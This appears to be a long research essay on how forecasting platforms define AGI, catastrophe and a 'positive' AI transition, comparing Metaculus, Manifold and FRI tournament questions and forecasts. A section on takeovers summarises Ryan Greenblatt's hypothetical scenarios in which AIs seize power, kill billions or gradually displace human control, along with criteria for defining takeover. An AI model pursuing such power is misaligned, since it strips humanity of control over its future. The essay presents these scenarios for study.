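One criterion is a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The organisers must tell the judges to ask difficult questions and try to identify the machine. A system has to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough, and the criterion doesn't specify how many judges it must fool. A later Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test does set a threshold, requiring at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. All the judges and human participants must also be experts on current AI. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for that question was May 2029.

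Nobody seems to have run a two-hour test of this kind on a current model. It would be expensive, and an AI company has little to gain from proving that its product can impersonate people. So there's no public evidence that any system has met this condition, and failure to meet it is very weak evidence about how capable the systems are.

The second test requires the AI to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent model, from instructions written for people, using whatever robotic hardware it needs. No robot is publicly known to have done this, so this is the condition that is most clearly unmet. The link to the kit's assembly guides now leads to a web archive, but this matters little because an equivalent model also counts.

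The third is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, usually called MMLU. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus question, has an older text that requires 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject. The March 2026 text, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the 90% average. Removing the minimum was sensible, whatever Metaculus's reason, because some subjects, notoriously virology, have many questions with faulty answer keys, and a system could have missed the minimum by answering them correctly. Leading models passed 90% on average in 2024, which meets the current condition.

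The last is APPS, a collection of programming problems. A system must solve 90% of the interview-level problems on its first try, with each solution passing every check. Current models would probably manage this if no more than one problem in ten has faulty checks. But developers have moved on to harder coding benchmarks and rarely report APPS scores.

The Metaculus question can also resolve without anyone running these tests, if a developer makes a confident and credible statement that its system could pass them, or if the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote that a system could. No developer seems to have made such a statement about the Ferrari kit test.

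Neither question has resolved. The table shows how their medians have moved. The 2022 figures come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Latest | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median for the general system moved less steadily than the table suggests, having already reached April 2030 in February 2025 before moving later again. It is now about ten years earlier than in 2022, while the median for weakly general AI has hardly changed, even though AI has improved enormously since then. One explanation is that the remaining obstacles to resolving the weak question, such as the end of the Loebner Prize and undisclosed training data, have little to do with what AI can do.

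The latest forecast for weakly general AI has a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, which has already passed. Some of the forecasts behind it may be out of date, but putting probability on a past date can also be reasonable. The question resolves to the date when a system's capabilities first became public, even if the judges recognise them much later, so a system already on sale may turn out to resolve it.

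### A company's announcement

A platform can avoid arguments about tests by asking whether a company will claim to have AGI. Such questions can be easy to settle. For example, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and resolved the question No.

Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI*, a contract on a cryptocurrency platform, requires an official announcement that explicitly says the company has achieved AGI. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. The listed prices imply a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029 and a 73% chance before 2031. Metaculus's forecasters give less than a 50% chance that the first general AI system will appear before 2029, so the traders seem to expect a company to claim AGI before any system meets Metaculus's criteria, which include assembling a model car.

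The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it can be to decide even whether advanced AI has arrived. According to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he thought it did. On its launch page, OpenAI does not claim that Astra is AGI.

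Brockman's statement probably doesn't meet the rule that Solflare gives. He welcomed people to an era without saying that OpenAI had achieved anything, and his personal opinion isn't obviously an official announcement. A slightly stronger statement from him might have resolved the contract without any change in Astra. Goldstuck notes that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a claim at a briefing is poor evidence that a system meets that definition. A company may also have commercial or legal reasons to make such a claim early or to avoid making it.

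### Growth as a trigger

People interested in AI's effects on the world often prefer to ask about transformative AI, defined as AI whose impact matches that of the industrial revolution. Even a clairvoyant couldn't resolve such a question without being told how large that impact was. Researchers have therefore replaced the comparison with a numerical threshold, usually world economic growth above 15% in a year. At that rate the economy doubles in about five years, compared with more than twenty at 3%.

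FRI used such a definition in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and discussed their forecasts in teams. Some of them later answered a survey that used other definitions of advanced AI. The table gives the superforecasters' median answers, as Hadshar reports them.

| Trigger | Forecast |
|---|---|
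| One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, does well on broad questions and APPS, and learns *Montezuma's Revenge* | 50% by 2060 |
| "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI" | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| AGI: "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or AI brings a comparably profound transformation (survey) | 13% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI: world GDP exceeds 115% of its previous record (survey) | 3.8% by 2070 |
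| The same growth threshold, without the name (tournament) | 2.75% by 2100 |

The tournament's growth question asked whether by 2100 "the global real GDP in a year" would "ever exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". Because the comparison is with the previous record rather than the year before, a recovery to earlier levels doesn't count. If a war cut world GDP from 100 to 80 and it rose to 95 the next year, growth would be almost 19%, but GDP would still be below its old peak.

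These superforecasters thought it about 75% likely that Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on risks from AI, would say by 2100 that AGI existed, but less than 3% likely that the world economy would grow by 15% in any year up to then. A forecaster who held both views would have to think that an AGI that met Bostrom's standard had at most a 4% chance of bringing such growth by 2100.

These forecasts may still be consistent. Forecasters put most of the probability of Bostrom's announcement after 2050, which would sometimes leave little time for growth to follow. Governments might also restrict the technology, or factories and power stations might take decades to build. Or forecasters may have thought that Bostrom would be satisfied with something less than a replacement for human labor. Their 13% for AGI by 2070 fits this last explanation, since it is lower than their 20.5% for Bostrom's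 announcement by 2050. Hadshar warns that the definitions differ too much to support firm conclusions. The medians also come from separate questions, so together they may not describe any one person's views.

People on Metaculus also expect AGI without 15% growth. Their latest median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.41% a year, with the middle half of the forecasts between 3.38% and 11.6%. Growth of 7.41% would be extraordinary by recent standards, but it is only about half of what this definition of transformative AI requires. Only 35 people have answered the question.

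In the company-run world of 2060 from the previous section, AI does nearly all the work, but incomes grow by only about 2% a year. A question about how that transition went would never apply if its trigger were 15% growth.

### Do forecasters answer the wording or the idea?

The XPT survey suggests that a name can matter more than its definition. It asked 23 experts on AI for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined by the 115% threshold, and their median was 15%. When it asked them about crossing the same threshold by 2100, without mentioning transformative AI, their median was 5%. The probability for 2100 should have been at least as high, because that period includes every year up to 2070. Apparently the term "transformative AI" made many of them think about AI, while the question without it made them think about GDP. The superforecasters were more consistent, giving 3.8% for 2070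 and 3% for 2100.

Metaculus users have argued for years about whether forecasters on its AGI questions are predicting when the resolution criteria will be met or when their own idea of AGI will arrive. Some say the median forecasts are much too early to come from people who have read the criteria. They point to the limit on SAT exams in the training data, and to chatbots that would give themselves away in a Turing test by refusing requests.

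Others reply that the criteria don't capture AGI very well anyway. Every test is quite short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. Conversely, an AI that could do all the world's office work but couldn't control a pair of robotic hands would never resolve the question about a general AI system.

The median forecasts can't settle this argument, because a forecaster could give an early date without being careless. On a strict reading, weakly general AI by September 2027 requires someone to stage a Loebner-style test and vouch for a model's training data within a year, which looks unlikely. But a careful reader might expect the question's author and his two experts to follow the spirit of the criteria and overlook a few details.

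Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* depends on which AI system resolves Metaculus's question about general AI. The market resolves Yes if its creator thinks calling that system AGI would be absurd, and No if he is comfortable with the name. If he can't decide, he may resolve it to a percentage, probably after polling a few AI safety researchers. As a rough guide, he will ask whether anything fundamental stops the system from running a company or developing new medicines, or whether it just needs more computing power and resources.

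The price was 76% in April 2026, but only a handful of people had traded and the stakes were tiny. The market also can't detect a trigger that comes too late. If the model car requirement delays the Metaculus question until twenty years after AI has transformed the economy, the system that finally builds the car will easily qualify as AGI, and the market will resolve No, just as it would if the trigger had come on time.

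Asking experts to judge doesn't remove the problem. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* required "industry experts" to agree that it had happened. One trader still followed Metaculus's text, betting No because of its *Montezuma's Revenge* and unified-system requirements. Another wanted to bet but rejected the rule because he thought industry experts were biased.

### Which criteria have aged well?

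The resolution criteria that have lasted best are those an outsider can check without anyone's cooperation. Winogrande and MMLU are still available, and anyone with a modest budget can run a new model on them. The model car test has lasted too, since a convincing video of a robot building one would persuade most people. Both questions also often allow comparable substitutes, so losing one dataset or toy kit doesn't matter much.

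Criteria that depend on a particular event or on private information have done much worse. The Loebner contest stopped within a year or so of becoming a criterion for AGI. The limit on SAT exams in training data was a reasonable attempt to stop systems from memorising the answers, but it only works if companies publish what they train on.

The criteria that are easiest to check have lost much of their meaning. In 2020, a 90% average on MMLU looked like a good sign of broad expertise. Several models have now passed it, and few people would call the first of them AGI. World GDP growth above 15%, by contrast, would still be remarkable in 2090, and statisticians will probably still be measuring GDP. But the figures arrive after the fact, and advanced AI could change a great deal without ever pushing growth that high.

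If a question requires a system to pass every test, a single obsolete test could delay its resolution for decades. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)* avoids this by using an average. Its trigger is an average score above 95% across ten equally weighted mental abilities, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 58%. But a system with full marks on nine abilities would need only 51% on the tenth. If the tenth were long-term memory, the system might meet the threshold and still be unable to hold down a job.

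## Can the question be settled by defining the bad outcomes instead?

Even after the date of AGI's arrival is settled, someone has to judge how the transition went, and failure looks much easier to define than success. People disagree about what makes a life go well, but almost nobody would call a transition positive if it had killed everyone they knew. Demographers also already count populations. Many question writers therefore define the bad outcomes, usually by the number of deaths, and treat everything else as success.

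### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

Metaculus's Ragnarök series starts from Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%...* (2018), which requires the fall to happen over a period of five years or less. Other questions in the series cover what would cause such a fall and whether each cause would reduce the population by 95% or more. The series counts a 95% fall as near extinction if it takes no more than 25 years.

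FRI's 2022 tournament, the XPT, used thresholds that look similar. According to Hadshar, it defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and it counted any fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.

The two 10% thresholds can give different results for a slow disaster, because the XPT counts deaths and Metaculus measures the change in population. The world currently gains about 70 million people a year. If a disaster killed an extra 820 million people (10% of humanity) evenly over five years, while other births and deaths continued as usual, the population would fall by only about 470 million, or less than 6%. That would count as a catastrophe in the XPT but not on Metaculus. The two thresholds give the same result for a sudden disaster, because the Metaculus question also allows periods shorter than five years.

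Both versions leave out disasters that take decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that probably nothing in recorded history would qualify. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but not within five years. A population that shrank by 1.5% a year for thirty years would lose more than a third of its people without losing 10% in any five-year period.

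The cause of deaths can also be harder to establish than the number. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that kills a billion people, and the system does exactly what they want. The series has a separate category for engineered pathogens, so two careful forecasters could easily attribute the deaths to different causes.

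The table shows the chance of an AI-caused disaster by 2100 under each threshold.

| Threshold | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls 10% within five years | Metaculus, September 2023 | 6.16% |
| | Metaculus, August 2025 | 9.8% |
| Population falls 95% within 25 years | Metaculus, September 2023 | 3.39% |
| | Metaculus, August 2025 | 2.2% |
| More than 10% die within five years | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
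| | XPT AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| | XPT AI experts, 2022 | 3% |

The 2023 Metaculus figures give more weight to people with good track records, and are about double those from June 2022. The 2025 figures are less refined and come from multiplying three ordinary medians: 35% for a 10% fall in population, 28% for AI being the cause of a catastrophe, and 22% for an AI catastrophe reducing the population by 95%.

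In the XPT, the experts' forecast for "10% dead" was four times their forecast for "fewer than 5,000 left", and the superforecasters' was almost six times theirs. This is partly because some teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. That is a decent argument that at least 5,000 people would survive, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and none on whether the people in those remote places would still have any say over the future.

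These percentages also include futures in which advanced AI never arrives. A question about how the transition went would apply only if it did arrive, and the risk is higher in that case. Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The second estimate was 3% when the deadline was 2200.

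### A collapse that lasts a million years

In April and May 2023, FRI recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks trying to understand why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, were mainly looking for short-range questions that might change the participants' minds, but they needed to define the disaster too. They chose "existential catastrophe", which they said would happen if either:

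- humanity goes extinct, or
- humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population stays below one million, continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

World GDP was roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so the economy would have to shrink by about 99%. At the end of the project, the worried group's median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

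The million-year period is less of a problem than it sounds, because any collapse has to begin before 2100. If the population is above a million and GDP is above $1 trillion when 2100 arrives, the question can resolve No that day. Someone would need to keep watching only if the world had already collapsed, and forecasting scores would matter little then.

A bigger problem is that duration is a strange substitute for "unrecoverable". If 800,000 people survived in ruins for 10,000 years and then rebuilt, the definition wouldn't count this as an existential catastrophe, although about 400 generations would have lived and died in the collapse. The definition could also include a future that many people would welcome. Nearly everyone might eventually choose to live as a digital mind, leaving half a million biological humans who are happy with their numbers. That future would count as a collapse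 if "human population" included only biological humans.

### Why FRI gave up on lost potential

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe more broadly, as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes an inescapable dystopia. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next hundred years. The XPT experts' 3% for extinction isn't directly comparable, because Ord's estimate covers more outcomes and runs to 2120.

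The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) at first wanted a definition close to Ord's. In the comments under its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Josh Rosenberg explained that his team interviewed experts and went back and forth over drafts, but "struggled to get satisfying resolution criteria" for unrecoverable dystopia and especially for lost potential. The advisers who were worried about AI risk thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered, so the team settled for those.

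They struggled for understandable reasons. Defining dystopia as a single government ruling the whole world for a million years would include a mild and democratic world federation. Also requiring low life satisfaction would exclude the federation, and FRI did use that measure elsewhere in the project, in a survey on long-term outcomes that counted average well-being below 4 out of 10 as a bad result. But that test would not count the company-run world of 2060 as bad, because its citizens are rich, healthy and probably quite pleased with their lives. Lost potential is even harder to judge, since someone would have to estimate what humanity could otherwise have achieved.

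When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the wider set of bad outcomes, the two groups gave similar forecasts. The set included extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in population because of misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend), and well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The worried group gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. On the narrower definition, the worried group's figure was more than 160 times the skeptics'. We can't tell how much the broader definition contributed to the closer agreement, because the broader question also had a deadline nine centuries later.

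### Takeovers that leave people alive

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same comments that FRI's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. He thought that in a typical takeover the economy would grow enormously, so GDP would stay far above $1 trillion. He also thought whoever was in power would keep some humans around, so the population would probably stay above a million.

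He described several futures that he would call existential catastrophes. The table applies the thresholds to four of them and to the company's world.

| Future | 10% dead in five years | Population down 95% | Fewer than 5,000 left | FRI's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs seize power and kill billions, but leave the survivors a tiny share of all resources | Yes | No | No | No |
| AIs gain control of a powerful country and gradually stop needing their human allies | No | No | No | No |
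| AIs win legal rights and peacefully earn most of the world's wealth | No | No | No | No |
| AIs kill all but a few hundred thousand people, then later help humanity recover | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One company rules everyone through its AI systems | No | No | No | No |

None of the five meets FRI's definition, even though the fourth involves the deaths of more than 99.9% of humanity. Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad the second and third are, since everyone alive could still live a full life with reasonable resources. He counted them as existential catastrophes because in each case humanity permanently loses control of its future. He added that totalitarian rule or a kind of collective insanity could also be one without an economic collapse.

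Rosenberg's first reply was that a lower death threshold hadn't changed the results much. FRI had also asked about the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, so the gap was still very large. This is a fair defence of the project's main finding, that the groups disagreed. It doesn't answer the objection about takeovers with few deaths, because those wouldn't meet a 60% threshold either.

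FRI had tried to ask about takeover separately. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. But this wording also covers futures that many people would like. Greenblatt asked about cases where humans follow the advice of AIs that really represent their interests, or deliberately hand control to AI successors they have chosen well. Rosenberg agreed that the question was "highly imperfect" and invited better proposals.

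Greenblatt's proposal had two conditions. First, the AIs in control must be able to kill or torture humans easily if they wanted to. Second, they must either not be intended successors, or be so badly misaligned that the people who appointed them would later think it much better to have had better-aligned AIs or to have kept control. "It's unfortunate that the actual operationalization has to be so complex," he wrote. Rosenberg thought the suggestion was a step in a helpful direction and said the key thing to define was control of resources and power. He promised to consider the suggestion for future questions on takeover.

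The wording is an improvement because it separates a takeover from a handover that people would endorse, but it still has trouble with the clairvoyance test. If the AIs never try to kill everyone, nobody may ever find out whether they easily could. The second part depends on what the people who appointed the AIs would think afterwards, and by then those people might be dead, or the AIs might have talked them into being satisfied. The proposal also leaves out the company's world, because if the AIs there obey the company, the company has taken over rather than the AIs.

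Rosenberg also said that extinction and collapse seemed to capture much of the risk for the worried participants, whose median was 20%. That may be right for those 11 people, but the definition makes a large difference for someone who shares Greenblatt's view. If they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI takeover at 40%, they should enter about 10% on FRI's question. That answer would be honest and accurate, but a reader who took the remaining 90% as the chance of a good outcome would be badly misled.

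### Did Metaculus forecasters contradict themselves?

Different definitions can also make consistent forecasts look contradictory. At one point, Metaculus forecasters gave human extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%, based on the ordinary medians, or 3.66%, based on forecasts weighted by track record.

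A 95% fall from today's population would leave about 400 million people, roughly as many as were alive in the fifteenth century. The weighted forecasts are consistent if humanity would have about an 8% chance of dying out after such a fall (0.3 divided by 3.66). For the ordinary medians to be consistent, that chance would have to be only 2.5%.

One question comes close to measuring this. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years...* asks how likely humanity is to die out that soon after its numbers drop below 400 million, assuming the drop happens by 2100. The median was 30% in December 2024. Applying that to the two implied figures gives the following:

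3.66% × 0.30 = 1.1%

12.16% × 0.30 = 3.6%

So the difference in definitions explains part of the gap. The ratio to the extinction forecast falls from 12 to nearly four for the weighted figure, and from 40 to 12 for the ordinary medians.

This test is rough, because only 36 people had answered the connecting question and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 6.5% to 60%. Someone at 6.5% could accept the weighted 3.66% and still put extinction at 0.24% without contradiction. Using the ordinary medians, they would get 0.8%, which is still too high. The rest of the gap probably comes more from who answered each question, and perhaps from forecasters who expect no reward if everyone dies.

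The Ragnarök figures also depend heavily on one unstable forecast, the chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* showed a median of 68% around October 2024. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* showed 57% that December, after only four more people had forecast, and 22% the following August. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) showed 30% by November 2025. If the other figures stay the same, a drop from 68% to 22% cuts the implied chance of near extinction from AI by two-thirds.

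By late 2025 most of the apparent contradiction had disappeared, at least for AI. The August figures imply a 2.2% chance that AI reduces the population by 95%. By October the forecast on the connecting question had fallen to 22%, and multiplying the two gives about a 0.5% chance of extinction from AI. That fits within the 1% chance of extinction from all causes on jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), although it leaves only about half a percentage point for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else.

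### Neither catastrophic nor positive

If "positive" means only that AI doesn't cause extinction, the XPT superforecasters gave the transition a 99.6% chance of being positive and the AI experts gave it 97%. Few of them would have said they were 97% confident of a good future.

Many futures lie in between. The company's world is one, at least for people who care about self-government. Another is a war fought with AI weapons that kills 700 million people, which is several times the death toll of the Second World War but less than 10% of the world's population. In AI-Fizzle, the future in which AI progress stalls, nothing terrible happens, but there is no transition either.

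In July 2025, Metaculus forecasts on Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak's five AI worlds gave a combined 83.5% to the four worlds other than Paperclipalypse, but only 47% to the two good ones. The difference, more than a third of the total probability, belonged to AI-Dystopia and AI-Fizzle. Treating "no catastrophe" as "positive" would count both of those worlds as successes.

Even the estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on how one combines the forecasts. In October 2024, when 70 people had answered will_aldred's question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, the median was 1% but the mean was 13.2%, because some forecasters gave very high figures. The estimated chance of avoiding extinction was therefore 99% using the median, or about 87% using the mean.

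At the lower thresholds, a catastrophe doesn't rule out a positive transition either. An AI disaster could kill 10% of humanity in 2045 and frighten governments into handling the technology well from then on. Someone looking back from 2300, when Metaculus plans to resolve its question on a positive transition, might reasonably decide that the transition had gone well overall. That judgment would be much harder to defend if humans had gone extinct, although someone who values AI successors as much as humans could still make it.

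A question about extinction gives an upper limit on the chance that the transition will be good for humanity. If the chance of extinction from AI is 3%, that limit is 97%. But the limit is a poor guide to policy. A plan to put one company permanently in charge of all advanced AI might cut the risk of extinction from 3% to 1% but raise the chance of permanent rule by that company from 10% to 40%. The plan would raise the chance of a positive transition from 97% to 99% if only extinction counts as bad, but lower it from 87% to 59% if the company's rule does too.

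## Which measurable outcomes can stand in for "positive"?

A death count can show that a transition was terrible, but question writers can't use it to distinguish a mediocre future from a wonderful one. They also need measures of how well things go. The usual approach is to ask several exact questions instead of one vague one, as Metaculus suggests for American decline. The writer still has to choose the questions, and somebody has to decide how to interpret an even mix of good and bad answers.

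### "Five Years After AGI"

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. Metaculus started it that July to help people plan for such a world. Unless a question indicates otherwise, forecasters should assume that AGI hasn't caused human extinction. The table shows some of the questions. The first five forecasts date from 2026 and the rest from November 2025.

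| Five years after AGI | Median forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Biological human population | 8.79 billion | 41 |
| People in extreme poverty | 6.47% | 35 |
| Yearly deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people | 70.7 | 14 |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% | 28 |
| Universal basic income | 25% chance | 181 |
| Happiness | 5.18 | 47 |
| Democracy | 13% | 36 |
| "AI philosophical competence" solved | 11% chance | 44 |
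| A "long reflection" under way | 5% chance | 31 |

Population is the most exact of these. Demographers will almost certainly publish a figure that can resolve Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024), and the word "biological" prevents an argument about whether digital people count. But the forecast in an earlier copy of the question was 8.89 billion, which is close to ordinary projections for the mid-2030s. Forecasters seem to expect AGI to make little difference to the number of people, and we would learn little from that number about how those people live.

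Poverty and infectious disease are better proxies because international agencies estimate both and nearly everyone agrees that lower is better. The employment question is just as exact, but people won't agree on which direction is good. About 60% of Americans aged 16 and over have jobs now. If only 40% do after AGI, tens of millions of people may be enjoying an early retirement, or they may be unable to earn a living. Nobody can use the ratio to measure "positive" without knowing which.

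Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?* has attracted far more forecasters than the other questions in the table. The writer of a question like this has to decide whether one country is enough, how large the payments must be, and whether rich people must receive them too. Those are matters of degree, so the writer can pick thresholds. Interpreting a Yes is harder, because a government might introduce a basic income after AI had made the country rich or after AI had put most of its voters out of work. A No is also hard to interpret, because a country could reject basic income and give every citizen shares in AI companies instead. Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* treats basic income as one of many proposals for universal benefits.

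will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?*, asks for a score. The forecast of 5.18 is near the present world average, if it refers to the 0–10 scale that surveys of life satisfaction commonly use. On democracy, a result of 13% would be a collapse if it meant the share of people living under any elected government, but it would be close to today's figure if it covered only people in liberal democracies. Numbers like these are only as clear as the definitions behind them, which usually come from a polling company or a research institute.

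The last two rows of the table also use vague terms. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill use "long reflection" for a period in which humanity, once it is safe, works out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible. Someone resolving the question would have to distinguish this from ordinary life, in which governments also postpone decisions and philosophers also argue. In *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?*, will_aldred (2024) asks roughly whether AI systems will be able to reason well about philosophy. A judge might need to know which philosophical answers were right before deciding that an AI could find them, so "solved" is no easier to apply than "positive".

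That question also seems to be the closest in the series to asking whether alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, has a solution. Elsewhere on Metaculus, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* asks whether the company will claim to have solved alignment for superintelligent AI by the end of June 2027. Forecasters put the chance at 1%. But in 2024 OpenAI broke up the team working on that goal, so the forecast may reflect the company's plans more than the state of alignment research.

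Most of the series assumes that humanity survives, so its forecasts leave out the worst futures. The overall chance of basic income after AGI is the 25% multiplied by the chance of survival. The series' own extinction question stands at 1%, which barely lowers the 25%. But the Metaculus employee who announced the series, in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, put the chance of doom at around 60%. If doom means extinction within five years of AGI, the 25% falls to 10%. The employee also warned readers to examine how forecasters are reasoning before giving much weight to some of their long-range predictions.

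The dates are also a little tight. The series ends in January 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by about the end of 2030 for anyone to know the answers by then. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system is November 2030, so there's roughly an even chance that the questions will need more time.

### From scenarios to metrics

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, developed a more systematic way of breaking a big question into small ones. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) begins with three scenarios for the world in 2025. As Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) summarises them, the US and China either maintain a tense balance, get on better while a global AI industry grows, or retreat from globalisation and develop AI nationally.

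CSET then broke scenarios into predictors and metrics, as Aiken and Page (2020) describe in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*. A predictor is a broad development that would make the scenario more or less likely, and a metric is something people can count. Forecasters answer questions about the metrics. In an invented example, the predictor could be "US–China tensions rise", the metric could be trade between the two countries, and the question could be "What will the US import from China in the first half of 2022?"

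Many metrics rise every year, so CSET projected each one's past trend and looked at how far the crowd's forecast differed from that projection. If imports had been growing by $10 billion a year and the crowd expected no growth, that would suggest more tension even though imports weren't falling. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reports that the crowd was more accurate than the projections, but acknowledges that some questions stayed open during the period they asked about, so forecasters may have seen some of the data. The crowd could also forecast trade accurately even if trade were a poor measure of tension.

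"A positive transition" lacks a baseline, among other things, and comparing outcomes with the trend before AGI would help supply one. If income was already growing by 2% a year before AGI, the growth in the company-run world of 2060 would not count as a benefit of the transition. This comparison assumes that the old trend would have continued without AGI.

CSET later tried bringing crowd forecasts into a debate among stakeholders about a big question, partly because policymakers can't tell how important a number is without context.

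### Metaculus's indexes

A Metaculus index answers a vague question with a number between −100 and 100, which is a weighted average of forecasts on narrower questions. According to Metaculus, whoever creates the index decides how much each question counts and whether a Yes is good or bad news. The weights can come from a quantitative method or be completely "vibes-based".

If a certain Yes scores 100, a certain No −100 and a 50% forecast 0, then two equally weighted questions at 70% and 40% score 40 and −20. The index is their average, 10. This average doesn't show how certain forecasters are about each question. An index of 0 could mean that they have no idea about any of the questions, or that they are sure half the answers will be good and half bad.

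One of these indexes, Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, covers how prepared the world will be if AGI arrives in 2030. Its questions came from a November 2024 workshop at The Curve, an AI conference. Participants each proposed three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI. They narrowed these down to eight, with each person distributing ten points among them. In the preliminary results, a question about laws requiring outside audits, transparency and compliance with AI companies' safety policies tied for first place with one about a public list of AI safety incidents.

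Participants had a reason to avoid questions with seemingly obvious answers, which would waste the oracle's time. Avoiding them makes the index responsive to news, but an index of how the transition went would also need outcomes that forecasters consider nearly certain, such as human survival. The two leading questions also concern preparations rather than results. A country might require audits and still end up with dangerous AI. Such questions suit an index of readiness, but someone using the index as a proxy for a positive transition would mostly be measuring effort.

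In July 2026, Metaculus listed two other indexes, one on how quickly society is adopting AI and one on threats to American democracy. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) is the unweighted average of the probabilities on 39 questions selected by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. Equal weighting is also a choice, and here it means that the president telling federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order counts as much as two losing candidates for governor or senator refusing to concede.

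*The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, praises the index for making its questions public but worries about who chooses them. One question on bribery mentions spending on a cryptocurrency linked to the president. The post considers this a Republican form of corruption so far, and argues that including it while overlooking something Democrats are more likely to do would bias the result. A reader of Metaculus's announcement alleged bias more bluntly. Metaculus replied that Bright Line Watch had also harshly criticised the Biden administration, but agreed to reconsider describing the group as nonpartisan.

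The post also treats the index's figures for 2021 to 2024 as less reliable than recent movements, because the group wrote the questions in 2025 and then checked which of the events had already happened. More recently, the expected level of threat for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and later settled at 39%. Even a slanted set of questions can show whether forecasters are getting more or less worried, as long as the set stays fixed. An index of a positive transition would probably also be better at showing whether prospects were improving than whether they were good.

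### How the weights decide the answer

Suppose AI changes longevity by +0.6, income by +0.5 and political freedom by −0.8, each on a scale from −1 to +1. With equal weights, the result is positive:

(0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8) / 3 = +0.1

If freedom counts twice as much as each of the others, it is negative:

(0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.8) / 4 ≈ −0.13

Choosing the weights still requires a value judgement, as it did with the index of welfare and self-government for the company-run world. Here the answer changes when freedom counts 1.375 times as much as each of the other components.

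The scale involves judgement as well. Suppose the writer decided that 20 extra years of life would count as +1, so a gain of 12 years gives longevity a score of +0.6. If the writer had reserved +1 for 40 extra years, the same gain would score +0.3, and the average with equal weights would be zero.

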